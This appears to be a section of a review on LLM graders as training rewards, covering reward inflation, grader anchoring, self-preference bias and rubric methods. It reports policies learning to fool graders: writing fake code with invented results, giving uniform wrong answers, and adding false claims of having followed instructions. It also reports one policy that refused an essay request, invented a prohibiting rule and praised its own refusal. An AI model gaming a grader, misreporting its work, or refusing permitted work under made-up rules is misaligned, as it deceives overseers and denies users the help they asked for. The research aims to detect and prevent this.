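Most of the error rates so far come from fixed sets of candidate answers. When a grader supplies the reward in training, the candidates keep changing, because each update makes the model more likely to produce answers the grader accepts, including wrong ones. A grader with a low false-accept rate before training can therefore have a very high one afterwards.

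Suppose a policy makes 100 attempts at a problem and 20 are correct. The grader accepts all 20, along with 8 of the 80 wrong ones, a false-accept rate of 10 percent. If training eliminates the rejected answers and keeps the accepted ones in the same proportions, about 71 percent of the policy's answers will be correct (20 of 28). The other 29 percent will be wrong answers that the grader accepts, so its false-accept rate will be 100 percent. Every answer will then earn the full reward, so the reward can't improve the policy further. If the grader had initially accepted 65 percent of the wrong attempts, only 28 percent of the final answers would be correct (20 of 72).

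### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Some grading errors do much more damage in training than others. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They graded the answers with an exact checker, to which they added different kinds of error. Both models started at about 20 percent accuracy. Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly changed final accuracy.

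Errors with a pattern were worse. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off early and ended at 64.3 percent, compared with 85.6 percent with the exact checker. When the word was "python", the model learned to write something that looked like code, followed by a made-up result, and accuracy collapsed to 0.6 percent. These figures are from *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies (Gupta and Joshi, 2026).

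A checker's initial error rate poorly predicted how bad the trained policy would be. One checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the true sum, and another accepted them on one side only. The one-sided checker made fewer errors at the start but produced a worse policy, probably because it pushed every answer in the same direction.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a grader errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce its errors. If errors are random, a correct answer receives an average reward of 1 − false-reject rate, and a wrong one receives the false-accept rate. The difference is 1 − false-accept rate − false-reject rate, the same factor that shrinks the gap between two models on a benchmark. As long as this difference is above zero, training still tends to move the policy toward correct answers. But model graders'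 errors often depend on length, tone or a stated source, and a policy can learn to produce all of these.

### A policy that convinces its grader

Zhou's experiments, cited earlier as evidence of anchoring, were designed to test this. The policy was Qwen3-4B, trained on school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Its reasoning mode was switched off, and it had to reply with only a brief trace of its working and a final answer. As a result, it solved only about 20 percent of the problems, which the same model can nearly always solve when it reasons.

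Qwen3-4B was also the grader. In each of two rounds, the policy wrote four answers to each of 128 questions, and the grader scored them without a reference. Training then paired accepted and rejected answers to the same question, making the accepted answer more likely and the rejected one less likely.

Zhou measured true accuracy by comparing the policy's final answers with GSM8K's own answers on 1,319 separate test questions. Neither the policy nor the grader had access to this check, and it did not affect the reward. Over three runs, the share of answers the grader passed rose from 72 to 94 percent on average, while accuracy stayed near 20 percent.

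The difference between those two figures is the grader-truth gap. Wrong answers that the grader accepts widen it, and correct answers that the grader rejects narrow it:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-accept rate − accuracy × false-reject rate

This gap is the excess that Lin and colleagues found on fixed candidates, so it can't exceed the share of wrong answers, 1 − accuracy. With accuracy at 20 percent, the gap can be at most 80 points, and after training it was 74. If the grader rejected no correct answers, it accepted about 92 percent of the wrong ones, up from 65 percent.

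Zhou repeated the experiment with four sizes of Qwen3, each serving as both policy and grader. The table gives averages over three runs on 128 test questions.

| Model size | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Grader's pass rate after | Gap after | Ceiling after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 18.0% | 15.9% | 79.4% | 63.5 | 84.1 |
| 4B | 30.5% | 29.9% | 90.9% | 60.9 | 70.1 |
| 8B | 32.0% | 33.1% | 95.1% | 62.0 | 66.9 |
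| 14B | 42.2% | 39.1% | 92.2% | 53.1 | 60.9 |

The larger models had a lower ceiling because they were more accurate, but their gaps came closer to it.

The evidence against the grader is that its pass rate rose by 22 points while the answers got no better. The flat accuracy alone doesn't show that the grader's reward taught nothing, because accuracy also failed to rise in a control run where the reward came from the true answers. Two short rounds of training with reasoning switched off were apparently too little to improve the policy under any reward.

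### Bigger graders and panels

Zhou found that wrong answers learned by training against one grader transferred to another, so they did not exploit only the first grader's quirks. Qwen3-14B accepted 77 percent of the errors from training against the smaller grader. The gap still reached 40 points when a Llama model graded the Qwen policy during training.

Requiring three graders from different families (Qwen, Llama and Gemma) to agree helped only partly. After training against the Qwen grader alone, 55 percent of the policy's wrong answers passed all three graders in one run, and the average over three runs was 65 percent. If the graders' errors in that one run had been independent, the figure would have been 47 percent. Training had created many of these shared errors. Of 255 answers that newly passed all three graders, 117 were on questions where none of the three had accepted the policy's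 earlier answer.

Using the panel as the training reward increased the share of wrong answers that all three graders accepted, from 41 to 73 percent. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not used in that reward, rose from 56 to 85 percent. A policy trained to satisfy several graders at once seems to learn whatever features lead all of them to accept an answer.

### Recomputing the answer or committing to one

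The ordinary prompt already included an instruction to solve the problem independently. Zhou's recompute prompt added instructions to do so before scoring and to reject the candidate when uncertain. With this prompt, the grader still accepted 71.9 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 1.2 percent under commit-first grading. The answers it committed to under commit-first grading were right 97 percent of the time.

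The recompute figure showed anchoring because it is far above 7 percent, the limit for an independent grader that solves 93 percent of the problems. That limit assumes the problems with wrong candidates are no harder for the grader than the rest. If all of the grader's failures fell on those problems, which made up about 70 percent of the set, the limit would still be only 10 percent.

A Llama grader with 8 billion parameters improved almost as much. It had accepted correct answers only 8 percentage points more often than wrong ones. With commit-first grading, the difference was 91 points and the false-accept rate was 3.5 percent.

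This improvement may not come entirely from committing, because the two prompts differ in other ways. Under the commit-first rule, a candidate passes only if it matches the committed answer, so the grader can't overrule its own result. The ordinary grader also had a 256-token reply limit, and its reply format put the score before the explanation. If the recompute prompt kept that format, the grader had little chance to recompute anything before scoring.

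The sample is also small. About 90 of the 128 candidates were wrong, so a rate of 1.2 percent means the grader accepted roughly one of them.

### Blind solving as the training reward

There is more data on blind solving. On all 1,319 test questions, it accepted 1.2 percent of the policy's wrong answers before the policy was trained against the ordinary grader and 1.0 percent afterwards. It also accepted 97 percent of the correct answers. The policy had learned to write more convincing answers, but the blind solver worked out each solution without reading them.

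Zhou then trained new policies with the blind solver's verdict as the reward. Across three runs, the solver accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, so its true false-accept rate is unlikely to be above 1 percent. On the same questions, training against the ordinary grader had raised that grader's false-accept rate from 65 to 89 percent. The policies' accuracy stayed flat with the blind solver, as it had with the ordinary grader, so the experiment shows that the blind solver's reward resists inflation but doesn't show that policies learn much from it.

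This was a favourable test, because only the solver could reason. It solved 93 percent of the problems, compared with 20 to 30 percent for the policy, so its answers were nearly as good as an answer key. A developer training the strongest available model has no solver so far ahead of the policy. GSM8K's whole-number answers also make matching easy.

Results were more mixed for a second policy, Gemma-3-12B. When it graded its own answers, its pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs, while accuracy stayed at about 24 percent. In those three runs, its false-accept rate rose from 54 percent to between 75 and 82 percent, and the share of its answers that hit the length limit rose from 14 percent to between 40 and 44 percent. The other two runs showed no inflation, so training against a grader doesn't always lead to this failure, even with the same model and data.

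Three Gemma runs showed no inflation when Qwen3-4B, as a blind solver, supplied the reward, and the false-accept rate was about 0.5 percent. Only two of these runs tested the remedy, because the other repeated a run that had shown no inflation with the ordinary grader either.

### Choosing among sixteen programs

Best-of-N sampling puts similar pressure on a grader without any training, because it also favours the wrong answers that the grader scores highest. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 LiveCodeBench problems and used hidden tests to check which ones worked. When the same model picked the best of the 16, the gap between the share of chosen programs it judged correct and the share that worked was 58.8 percentage points, compared with 20 points for a single program. Picking from 16 programs instead of taking one raised the share that worked only from 27 to 29 percent.

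The next table shows the gap, in points, for the best of 16 programs with four sizes of Qwen3 grader. In the last column, the grader had to commit to a complete program instead of a sketch.

| Grader | Ordinary grading | Commit-first | Commit-first, complete program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 58.8 | 63.7 | 66.4 |
| 4B | not given | 30.8 | not given |
| 8B | 37.8 | 22.7 | 23.1 |
| 14B | not given | 22.5 | 19.7 |

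Committing to its own solution first made the smallest grader worse, because most of its solutions were wrong. It clearly helped the 8B grader. Zhou concludes that it helped every larger grader, but there are no ordinary figures for the 4B and 14B models, so the direct evidence covers only the 8B. Even the best result leaves a gap of about 20 points, whereas results on school mathematics were near-perfect. Here the grader has to judge whether someone else's program does the same job as its own, rather than simply match two numbers.

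The wording of the prompt mattered as much as the choice of grader. A Llama grader's pass rate was 10.6 points below the true rate with a strict instruction and 72.2 points above it with a lenient one.

### When the policy supplies its own reference

Zhou's blind solver stayed more capable than the policy throughout training. Alternatively, the policy can be its own solver, which saves the compute a separate grader would use. It answers each question several times, and its most common answer becomes the reference. With this majority-vote reward, no model reads the candidate's explanation.

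The method can work well at first. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which only 37 percent of the majority answers were right at the start of training, yet 92 percent of the rewards were correct. Most wrong attempts didn't match the wrong majority answer, so they correctly earned no reward. This happens when c, the chance that two wrong answers match, is low.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain why the remaining errors may do little harm. Each update combines many problems. If the majority answer is wrong in a different way on each, the errors largely cancel, while the contributions from correct answers add up. To test this, they corrupted 20 percent of the rewards computed from an answer key. Random corruption left the direction of the update intact. When they rejected the longest correct answers and accepted the shortest wrong ones, the update's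 cosine similarity to the uncorrupted update fell to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction.

After 20 steps with the majority-vote reward, Qwen3-4B-Base had gained 23.7 points on single attempts at MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 26.2 points with the answer key. But when the most common answer from 64 attempts was scored, the gain was only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9 with the key. Training with the majority-vote reward had mainly made the model more likely to give the answer it already gave most often.

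With longer training, a model's attempts can converge on the same wrong answer. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a small Qwen model trained on majority votes came to answer "1" to almost everything. Its average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 as its accuracy fell from 44.0 to 2.4 percent. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same on an unrelated problem about a wheel. Because all its attempts agreed, each earned the full reward.

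Hiding the candidate answer from the solver therefore isn't enough if training also changes the solver. If the reward comes from a majority vote over the policy's own answers, the policy can always match the vote by giving the same answer every time. A separate, fixed solver prevents this because training doesn't change its answers.

### Rewards without reference answers that raised accuracy

Two other studies trained policies against graders that had no reference and no requirement to solve the problem first, and accuracy rose.

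In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) used a fixed copy of Qwen 2.5 7B to grade a policy that started from the same model. One task was Countdown, where the aim is to combine given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 19, (7 × 3) − 2 is a valid answer. The grader saw only the part of the reply marked as the answer, so the policy had less text with which to influence the grade.

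Researchers tried four grading prompts on Countdown. With three of them, the policy learned to fool the grader, and its rewards increasingly diverged from actual correctness. With the fourth and most explicit prompt, accuracy rose by about 20 percent, similar to the gain with an exact checker. However, the researchers had refined this prompt specifically to reduce false accepts. They could measure those only because Countdown has an exact checker, so someone without one wouldn't know which prompt to trust.

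On simple integration problems, the grader accepted about 10 percent of wrong answers and rejected about 10 percent of correct ones. The false-accept rate rose gradually during training, but accuracy still improved. On the qualifying exam of the 2025 MIT Integration Bee, the policy's score rose by 8 percentage points to 43 percent. The exam has only 20 problems, so the gain amounts to fewer than two extra problems per attempt.

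In a further experiment, GPT-4o, which scores 42 percent on the same exam, graded a stronger policy that improved from 50 to 67 percent. As a blind solver, GPT-4o would probably have rejected more than half of the correct answers, since it would have had to find each integral itself. Checking a proposed integral is easier, because differentiating it should give back the original function. Blind solving is therefore a poor fit for tasks where checking is much easier than solving. It is also a poor fit for Countdown, where a problem can have several correct answers. For example, 2 × 7 + 5 and (7 × 3) − 2 both make 19.

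Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) ran a more tightly controlled comparison in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. Their grader is a decision model, the kind that Subramanian tested, with about 26 billion parameters. It returns the probability that a response's final answer is correct. They adjusted these probabilities using 1,024 labelled answers from other models, so that answers scored at 80 percent would be right about 80 percent of the time. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on competition mathematics for 100 steps, with the adjusted probability as the reward.

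| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary grader, same base model | 75.5% |
| Calibrated decision model | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The random reward serves as a control because Qwen models sometimes improve in mathematics whatever the reward. Here it produced almost no gain, so the other gains came from the graders. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below true accuracy throughout, with no sign of inflation. Average response length grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens, but training on the answer key lengthened responses just as much.

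The results don't show that calibration was the reason. The ordinary grader's probability comes from the same underlying model, and the 1.3-point difference between the two is within the noise. A simpler explanation is that a policy can learn from a grader 15 times its size. The study has one run per reward, covers only mathematics, and comes from FuturixAI, the company that built the decision model.

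### Does the ceiling explain the difference?

Zhou argues that policies are most at risk when their accuracy is low, because the gap between the grader's scores and the truth then has room to grow. If so, the calibrated reward may have worked only because the policy was already accurate. Agnihotri and Kapoor also trained on 1,758 problems that the policy mostly failed, so their results can be used to check this.

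On those problems, the policy's answers were right only 17 percent of the time, so the ceiling was about 83 points, slightly higher than Zhou's 80. The average predicted probability of a correct answer was 28 percent, a gap of 11 points compared with Zhou's 74. The share of wrong answers that the grader judged correct stayed at 9 to 10 percent throughout the 50 steps. MATH500 accuracy rose to 74.1 percent, somewhat less than the 75.3 percent reached with the answer key. (The reward on these problems also gave partial credit for correct steps.)

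Two other experiments support this. Simonds and colleagues used the same starting policy and task for all four Countdown prompts, so the ceiling was the same, but three prompts failed and one held up. Egashira and colleagues started every run at about 20 percent accuracy, and the results ranged from successful learning to complete collapse.

The ceiling therefore limits how large the inflation can get, but it doesn't predict whether inflation will happen. For example, if a policy is right 95 percent of the time, no grader can overrate its accuracy by more than 5 percentage points.

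A better clue is the share of accepted answers that are correct, since training reinforces the accepted answers. In Zhou's main experiment, the grader passed 72 percent of answers when only 20 percent were right, so at most 28 percent of the accepted answers were correct. On the hard problems, the decision model accepted 65 percent of the correct answers and roughly 10 percent of the wrong ones, so about 58 percent of the accepted answers were correct. The studies also differ in their policies, training methods and grader size, so this comparison suggests an explanation without proving it.

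Part of the contrast comes from the training setups rather than the graders. Zhou's policy couldn't improve even when the true answers were used as its reward, while Qwen3-1.7B gained 4.7 points with that kind of reward. Only the second setup could therefore have shown a grader raising accuracy.

These results also weaken the case for always making a grader commit to its own answer. A large grader with few false accepts provided a useful reward without this step, at least for a while. Commit-first grading and blind solving remain most attractive when the grader is no stronger than the policy but can solve the problems if it tries.

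### Graders that reason

Training runs of 50 or 100 steps may be too short for a policy to discover a grader's weaknesses. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained policies for up to 1,200 steps and compared graders that reason before scoring with graders that score immediately. The tasks were general chatbot requests with no reference answer to match. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a larger model used as the standard of quality, scored both the examples used to train the smaller graders and the finished policies.

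The graders without reasoning failed at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Policies trained against them earned nearly the maximum reward, but the scores gpt-oss-120b gave those policies eventually fell. Using a larger grader delayed this decline but did not prevent it.

Policies trained against the reasoning graders kept earning higher scores from gpt-oss-120b, with a sharp rise after 700 to 1,000 steps. The researchers read the output of the highest-scoring policy, based on Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it had stopped answering requests. Asked for an essay on personal habits, it refused, invented a rule that prohibited such essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. Both the grader used in training and gpt-oss-120b scored such responses highly, even after the researchers rewrote the prompt to warn against them. The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 preferred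 this policy's responses to creative writing requests over those of Gemini 2.0 Flash 89.6 percent of the time.

Reasoning therefore changed which graders the policy fooled but did not make the policy more helpful. From the scores alone, the researchers would have reported a great success. Zhou's hidden check avoids this problem because it compares numbers, so persuasive wording can't affect the result.

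The successful reasoning graders had first imitated gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. Reasoning graders trained by reinforcement learning alone led to the same decline as graders without reasoning. Graders with shorter reasoning also did worse than those with longer reasoning. Imitation may have given the small graders the same weaknesses as gpt-oss-120b, so a policy that learned to fool one could fool the other.

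These differences did not show up in static tests. A 14-billion-parameter grader without reasoning, which received written criteria for each request, agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more than the best reasoning grader did (89.7 versus 89.3, where 100 is perfect agreement). Policies trained against it still learned to exploit it.

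## What can a grader do when there is no single right answer?

*REVISEVAL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks which word group "happy" and "joyful" belong to. One candidate answers "Emotions". The other answers "Happy -> Emotions", which leaves out "joyful". GPT-4's own answer is that the two words are synonyms, which is also reasonable. With that answer as its reference, GPT-4 criticises both candidates for not mentioning synonyms and chooses the incomplete one. It makes the same choice without a reference, so its own answer only adds another bad reason for that choice.

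Essays, advice and long factual answers can be good in many ways, so a grader that compares candidates with its own answer may use resemblance as a shortcut and favour the closest match.

Even a reference written by a person can mislead a grader in this way. When GPT-4 scored endings for short stories, its rank correlation with human scores (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) was 0.24 without a reference and 0.18 with a human-written ending as the reference.

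*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* also tested whether graders judge pairs of open-ended answers better when they use their own answer as a reference. Eleven graders agreed with the human choice 72.3 percent of the time with a basic prompt and 73.3 percent with their own answer added, a difference within the margin of error. Using an answer from GPT-4o, a stronger model, in the same way gave 74.0 percent. Agreement rose to 79.1 percent when the prompt also explained how to use GPT-4o's answer to check facts and spot irrelevant content. Simply telling the graders to pick the candidate more similar to GPT-4o's answer gave 77.7 percent. Similarity to a strong model's answer can therefore be a good guide on a fixed test, but a policy in training could learn to imitate the reference's style without its substance.

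### Graders prefer their own text

A self-derived reference may also strengthen *self-preference*, a grader's tendency to favour text that it wrote or that resembles its own. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, measured this with eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Each model answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing who had written them. For each answer, the researchers calculated:

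answer rank bias = average rank from the other seven graders − rank from the model that wrote it

Rank 1 is best, so a positive value means a model ranks its own answer higher than the other models do. All the graders rank the same answer, so its quality alone does not produce a positive value. All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. The bias persisted when the researchers removed the scoring criteria from the prompt, and revealing who wrote each answer reduced it by only about 0.09 places. The bias was smaller in simulated consultations with patients, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

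These figures don't show whether the graders favored answers that matched their own style or answers that matched their own medical opinions. A model that favors a treatment will recommend it and also approve of answers that recommend it. Style probably plays some part, since Ansari and colleagues cite earlier work in which graders gave higher scores than people did to text that was predictable to the model. Solving the question first wouldn't address either cause, because the grader's own answer would have the same style and opinions.

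Objective criteria don't remove self-preference bias either. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) turned hidden tests for programs into yes-or-no criteria. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when it had written the program itself as when an unrelated model had. Such errors were rare, since 97 percent of GPT-5's verdicts were correct. For most other graders, the ratio was below 2. The misunderstanding that causes a bug may also prevent the model from noticing it. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points.

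Some models underrate their own answers, and others overrate them. In *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o rated its own answers 38 percent lower than other graders did, while GLM-4-Flash rated its own 90 percent higher. *UDA* has each grader write its own answer to help detect this bias. A small network measures how closely each candidate resembles the grader's answer and adjusts how much the grader's verdict counts. This raised the average correlation with human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81. The network learns to move each grader toward the average of all the graders, so a bias that most of them share would remain.

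### RevisEval: turning the candidate into the reference

RevisEval, the method proposed in the study with the "happy" and "joyful" example, avoids comparing the candidate with an unrelated answer. It builds the reference from the candidate:

1. A model reads the instruction, the candidate and the quality to assess, such as fluency, and rewrites the candidate to improve it.
2. The rewritten version becomes the reference.
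3. The grader compares the original candidate with this reference and gives a score.

For a pair of candidates, the software picks one at random for the reviser to rewrite. The reviser also sees the other candidate, with a warning that it may contain mistakes.

In one example, the task is to continue a story about a two-year-old cousin eating an apple. The candidate is a clumsy ending in which he drops some apples and has a hard time. In the human-written ending, he chokes on a piece of apple at a party. Compared with that reference, the candidate looks irrelevant, and GPT-4 gave it 1 point. A revised version of the candidate keeps the dropped apples but makes the events easier to follow. With this version as the reference, GPT-4 gave the candidate 3 points, closer to the human score of 3.8.

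Zhang and colleagues compared RevisEval to grading without a reference and to grading against a fixed reference. Humans wrote the fixed references for the first four tasks in the table, and GPT-4's own answers were used for the other three. GPT-4 was the grader throughout.

| Task | Measure | No reference | Fixed reference | RevisEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Rank correlation | 0.318 | 0.326 | 0.336 |
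| Translation | Rank correlation | 0.346 | 0.415 | 0.407 |
| Describing data in words | Rank correlation | 0.380 | 0.374 | 0.379 |
| Story endings | Rank correlation | 0.238 | 0.176 | 0.251 |
| MT-Bench | Accuracy on pairs | 81.2% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| AlpacaFarm (general requests) | Accuracy on pairs | 70.9% | 67.7% | 72.9% |
| LLMBar | Accuracy on pairs | 72.6% | 79.9% | 79.0% |

RevisEval's advantage over a fixed reference is largest on story endings and AlpacaFarm, where good answers vary most. Its advantage over no reference is mostly small. The extra call to the model doesn't fully explain this smaller advantage, because a majority vote over three reference-free verdicts reached only 74.9 percent on LLMBar. RevisEval also made GPT-4 less sensitive to the order of the candidates. Swapping them changed 7.9 percent of its LLMBar verdicts, compared with 17.9 percent without a reference.

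### Does RevisEval bring anchoring back?

RevisEval makes its reference by revising the candidate answer, so the reference lacks the independence of a blind solution. The method works only if the reviser finds the candidate's mistakes. For example, if a candidate claims that a price is unchanged after a 20 percent cut and a 20 percent rise, the reviser might improve the explanation but keep the wrong conclusion. The reference would then agree with the candidate, and comparing the two would confirm the mistake.

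The LLMBar result is consistent with this risk. Its pairs come closest to having one right answer, and on them GPT-4's own answer did better as a reference than the revised candidate, by less than one point. A language model rated the correctness of the revised references at 4.75 out of 5, and the original answers at about 3.2. But a model that misses an error while revising may also miss it while rating. Choosing at random which candidate to revise stops the method from always favouring the first one, but the choice could still affect individual verdicts. Researchers could test this by revising each candidate in turn and counting how often the verdict changes.

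RevisEval is therefore better suited to judging style, fluency and completeness than correctness. It also seems risky as a training reward, because Zhou's policy learned to write wrong answers that its grader accepted, and a reviser built on the same model might well leave those errors in place.

### Looking up facts before reading the answer

Questions of fact can also have more correct answers than the reference lists. If two actors played a role and the reference names only one, a grader that follows the reference will reject the other. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* reports 66 wrongly strict verdicts, most of them caused by incomplete references like this, and only 5 wrongly lenient ones.

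Giving graders retrieved facts corrected many of these errors. Among the answers used to develop the study's method, human annotators judged 26 correct that the original reference-based labels had marked wrong. Graders that saw only the references gave these 26 answers an average score of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1, compared with 0.65 to 0.78 from graders that also had retrieved facts.

The study's own grader, FactForm, looks up facts using only the question, so the candidate answer can't influence the evidence. A model writes up to three Wikipedia searches, and a second call turns the results into a short note. The grader uses the same note for every answer to the question. It then fills in a fixed form, which a program converts into a score. An answer that matches a reference gets full marks, minus any deduction for factual errors. Otherwise, the grader judges the answer against the note and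 uses its own knowledge only if the note doesn't settle the matter.

The researchers tested FactForm on new answers, 384 of which people had judged correct or incorrect. The table shows the average scoring error, where 0 is perfect.

| Grader | Error on correct answers | Error on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| References only, yes-or-no verdict | 0.198 | 0.027 |
| FactForm | 0.082 | 0.073 |

FactForm was much less strict, but it also gave more credit to wrong answers. The facts explain only part of the improvement, since the same form without the note had an error of 0.115 on correct answers. Much of the rest probably came from letting the grader use its own knowledge when an answer didn't match the references. On answers originally labeled correct, the simple yes-or-no grader was more accurate than FactForm, so the extra work may not be worthwhile when references are complete.

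All of these answers were short, such as names and dates. A long answer may make dozens of claims, and a note written from the question alone won't cover them all. The grader could search for each claim separately, but then it would check only what the candidate included and could miss an important omission.

### Committing to criteria

When a grader can't usefully commit to one answer, it can first write a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. A typical prompt, from *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), shows the model only the user's request. It asks the model to outline what a strong answer needs to cover and how answers are likely to fail, then write four to seven questions that a grader can check separately. For an essay on Napoleon's influence on Europe, one question might be whether the essay explains a lasting effect of his legal reforms. Many different essays could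 meet that criterion, but using bullet points would not be enough to meet it.

When grading advice, a grader may need to treat its criteria as alternatives. *TutorCaseBench* (2026), which grades advice on helping students with challenging behaviour, counts a response as successful if it meets any one criterion. Requiring several could favour vague responses that mention every approach over responses that apply one well.

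Some methods let the candidates influence the criteria. *CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024) has a model write new criteria for each request before scoring, but the model may see both candidates as it writes them. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) argue that criteria based on the differences between candidates can miss a requirement that all candidates meet or all break. They trained a small model, ReVeR, to write criteria from the request alone. Its criteria matched those of human experts better than criteria from a model trained on such differences, with F1 scores of 32.1 versus 23.6 percent on chat requests. The two systems also differ in other ways, so writing the criteria before seeing the candidates may not explain the whole gap.

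A grader with a good criterion still needs a reliable way to check it. One request was for a response containing the letter "p" at least 15 times. ReVeR and a competing grader wrote the same criterion, but ReVeR ran a program that counted 16 in one response and 13 in the other. The competitor relied on reading and chose the wrong response every time. When Liu and Wang used the competitor to train a policy, the policy learned to include claims that it had followed the instructions. These claims appeared in 56 of 541 responses, compared with 1 before training and at most 2 after training with ReVeR.

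### Does it matter when the grader writes the criteria?

A direct test would have the same grader write criteria before and after reading the candidates it will grade, then compare the verdicts. None of these studies does that. The closest experiment is in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), where graders wrote criteria either from the request alone or after also seeing eight sample responses. The samples came from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro and were separate from the pair to be graded. The table shows accuracy on JudgeBench, where one response is objectively correct, and on human votes from Chatbot Arena.

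| Criteria | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, human votes | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, human votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| From the request alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| With sample responses | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| With samples, then refined | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

Both graders did worse with criteria written from the request alone than with no criteria. Those criteria were probably too general, since a criterion that both responses meet can't show which is better. When more than two of the samples meet a criterion, the refined method splits it into narrower ones. The samples may also have helped because eight attempts at a question with a right answer give the grader a good idea of what that answer is.

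This result is a serious objection to writing criteria from the request alone, but training can reduce the problem. With criteria written this way, ReVeR's base model averaged 57.0 percent across 11 sets of paired responses before training and 68.1 percent afterwards. A possible compromise is to show the grader responses from other models, so that it can see how answers tend to differ without the graded response influencing the criteria.

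Model-written criteria still differ a good deal from human ones. *RubricRAG* (2026) found rank correlations of only 0.33 to 0.55 between scores based on the two. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that rubrics raise accuracy on ordinary examples but lower it on examples designed to mislead, partly because a grader may ignore whatever the rubric leaves out.

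When a question has a correct answer, criteria are a poor substitute for it. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), removing the detailed criteria made no measurable difference as long as the graders had the official answer. With neither, their scores no longer distinguished good responses from bad ones, except on questions the graders could solve themselves.

### What a grader can commit to in each kind of task

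The last column of the table rates the evidence that each kind of commitment improves verdicts.

| Task | What the grader can commit to before reading the candidate | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | Its own final answer, which a program compares with the candidate's | Strong if the grader reliably solves the problems; otherwise it rejects many correct answers |
| Code with tests | Its own program or a set of tests, run on the same inputs | Moderate for running tests; limited for the grader's own program, which helps only capable graders |
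| Long factual answer | Notes on facts retrieved from the question alone | Moderate for short answers; untested for long ones |
| Creative writing | Criteria written from the request alone | Weak and mixed; untrained graders can do worse than with no criteria |
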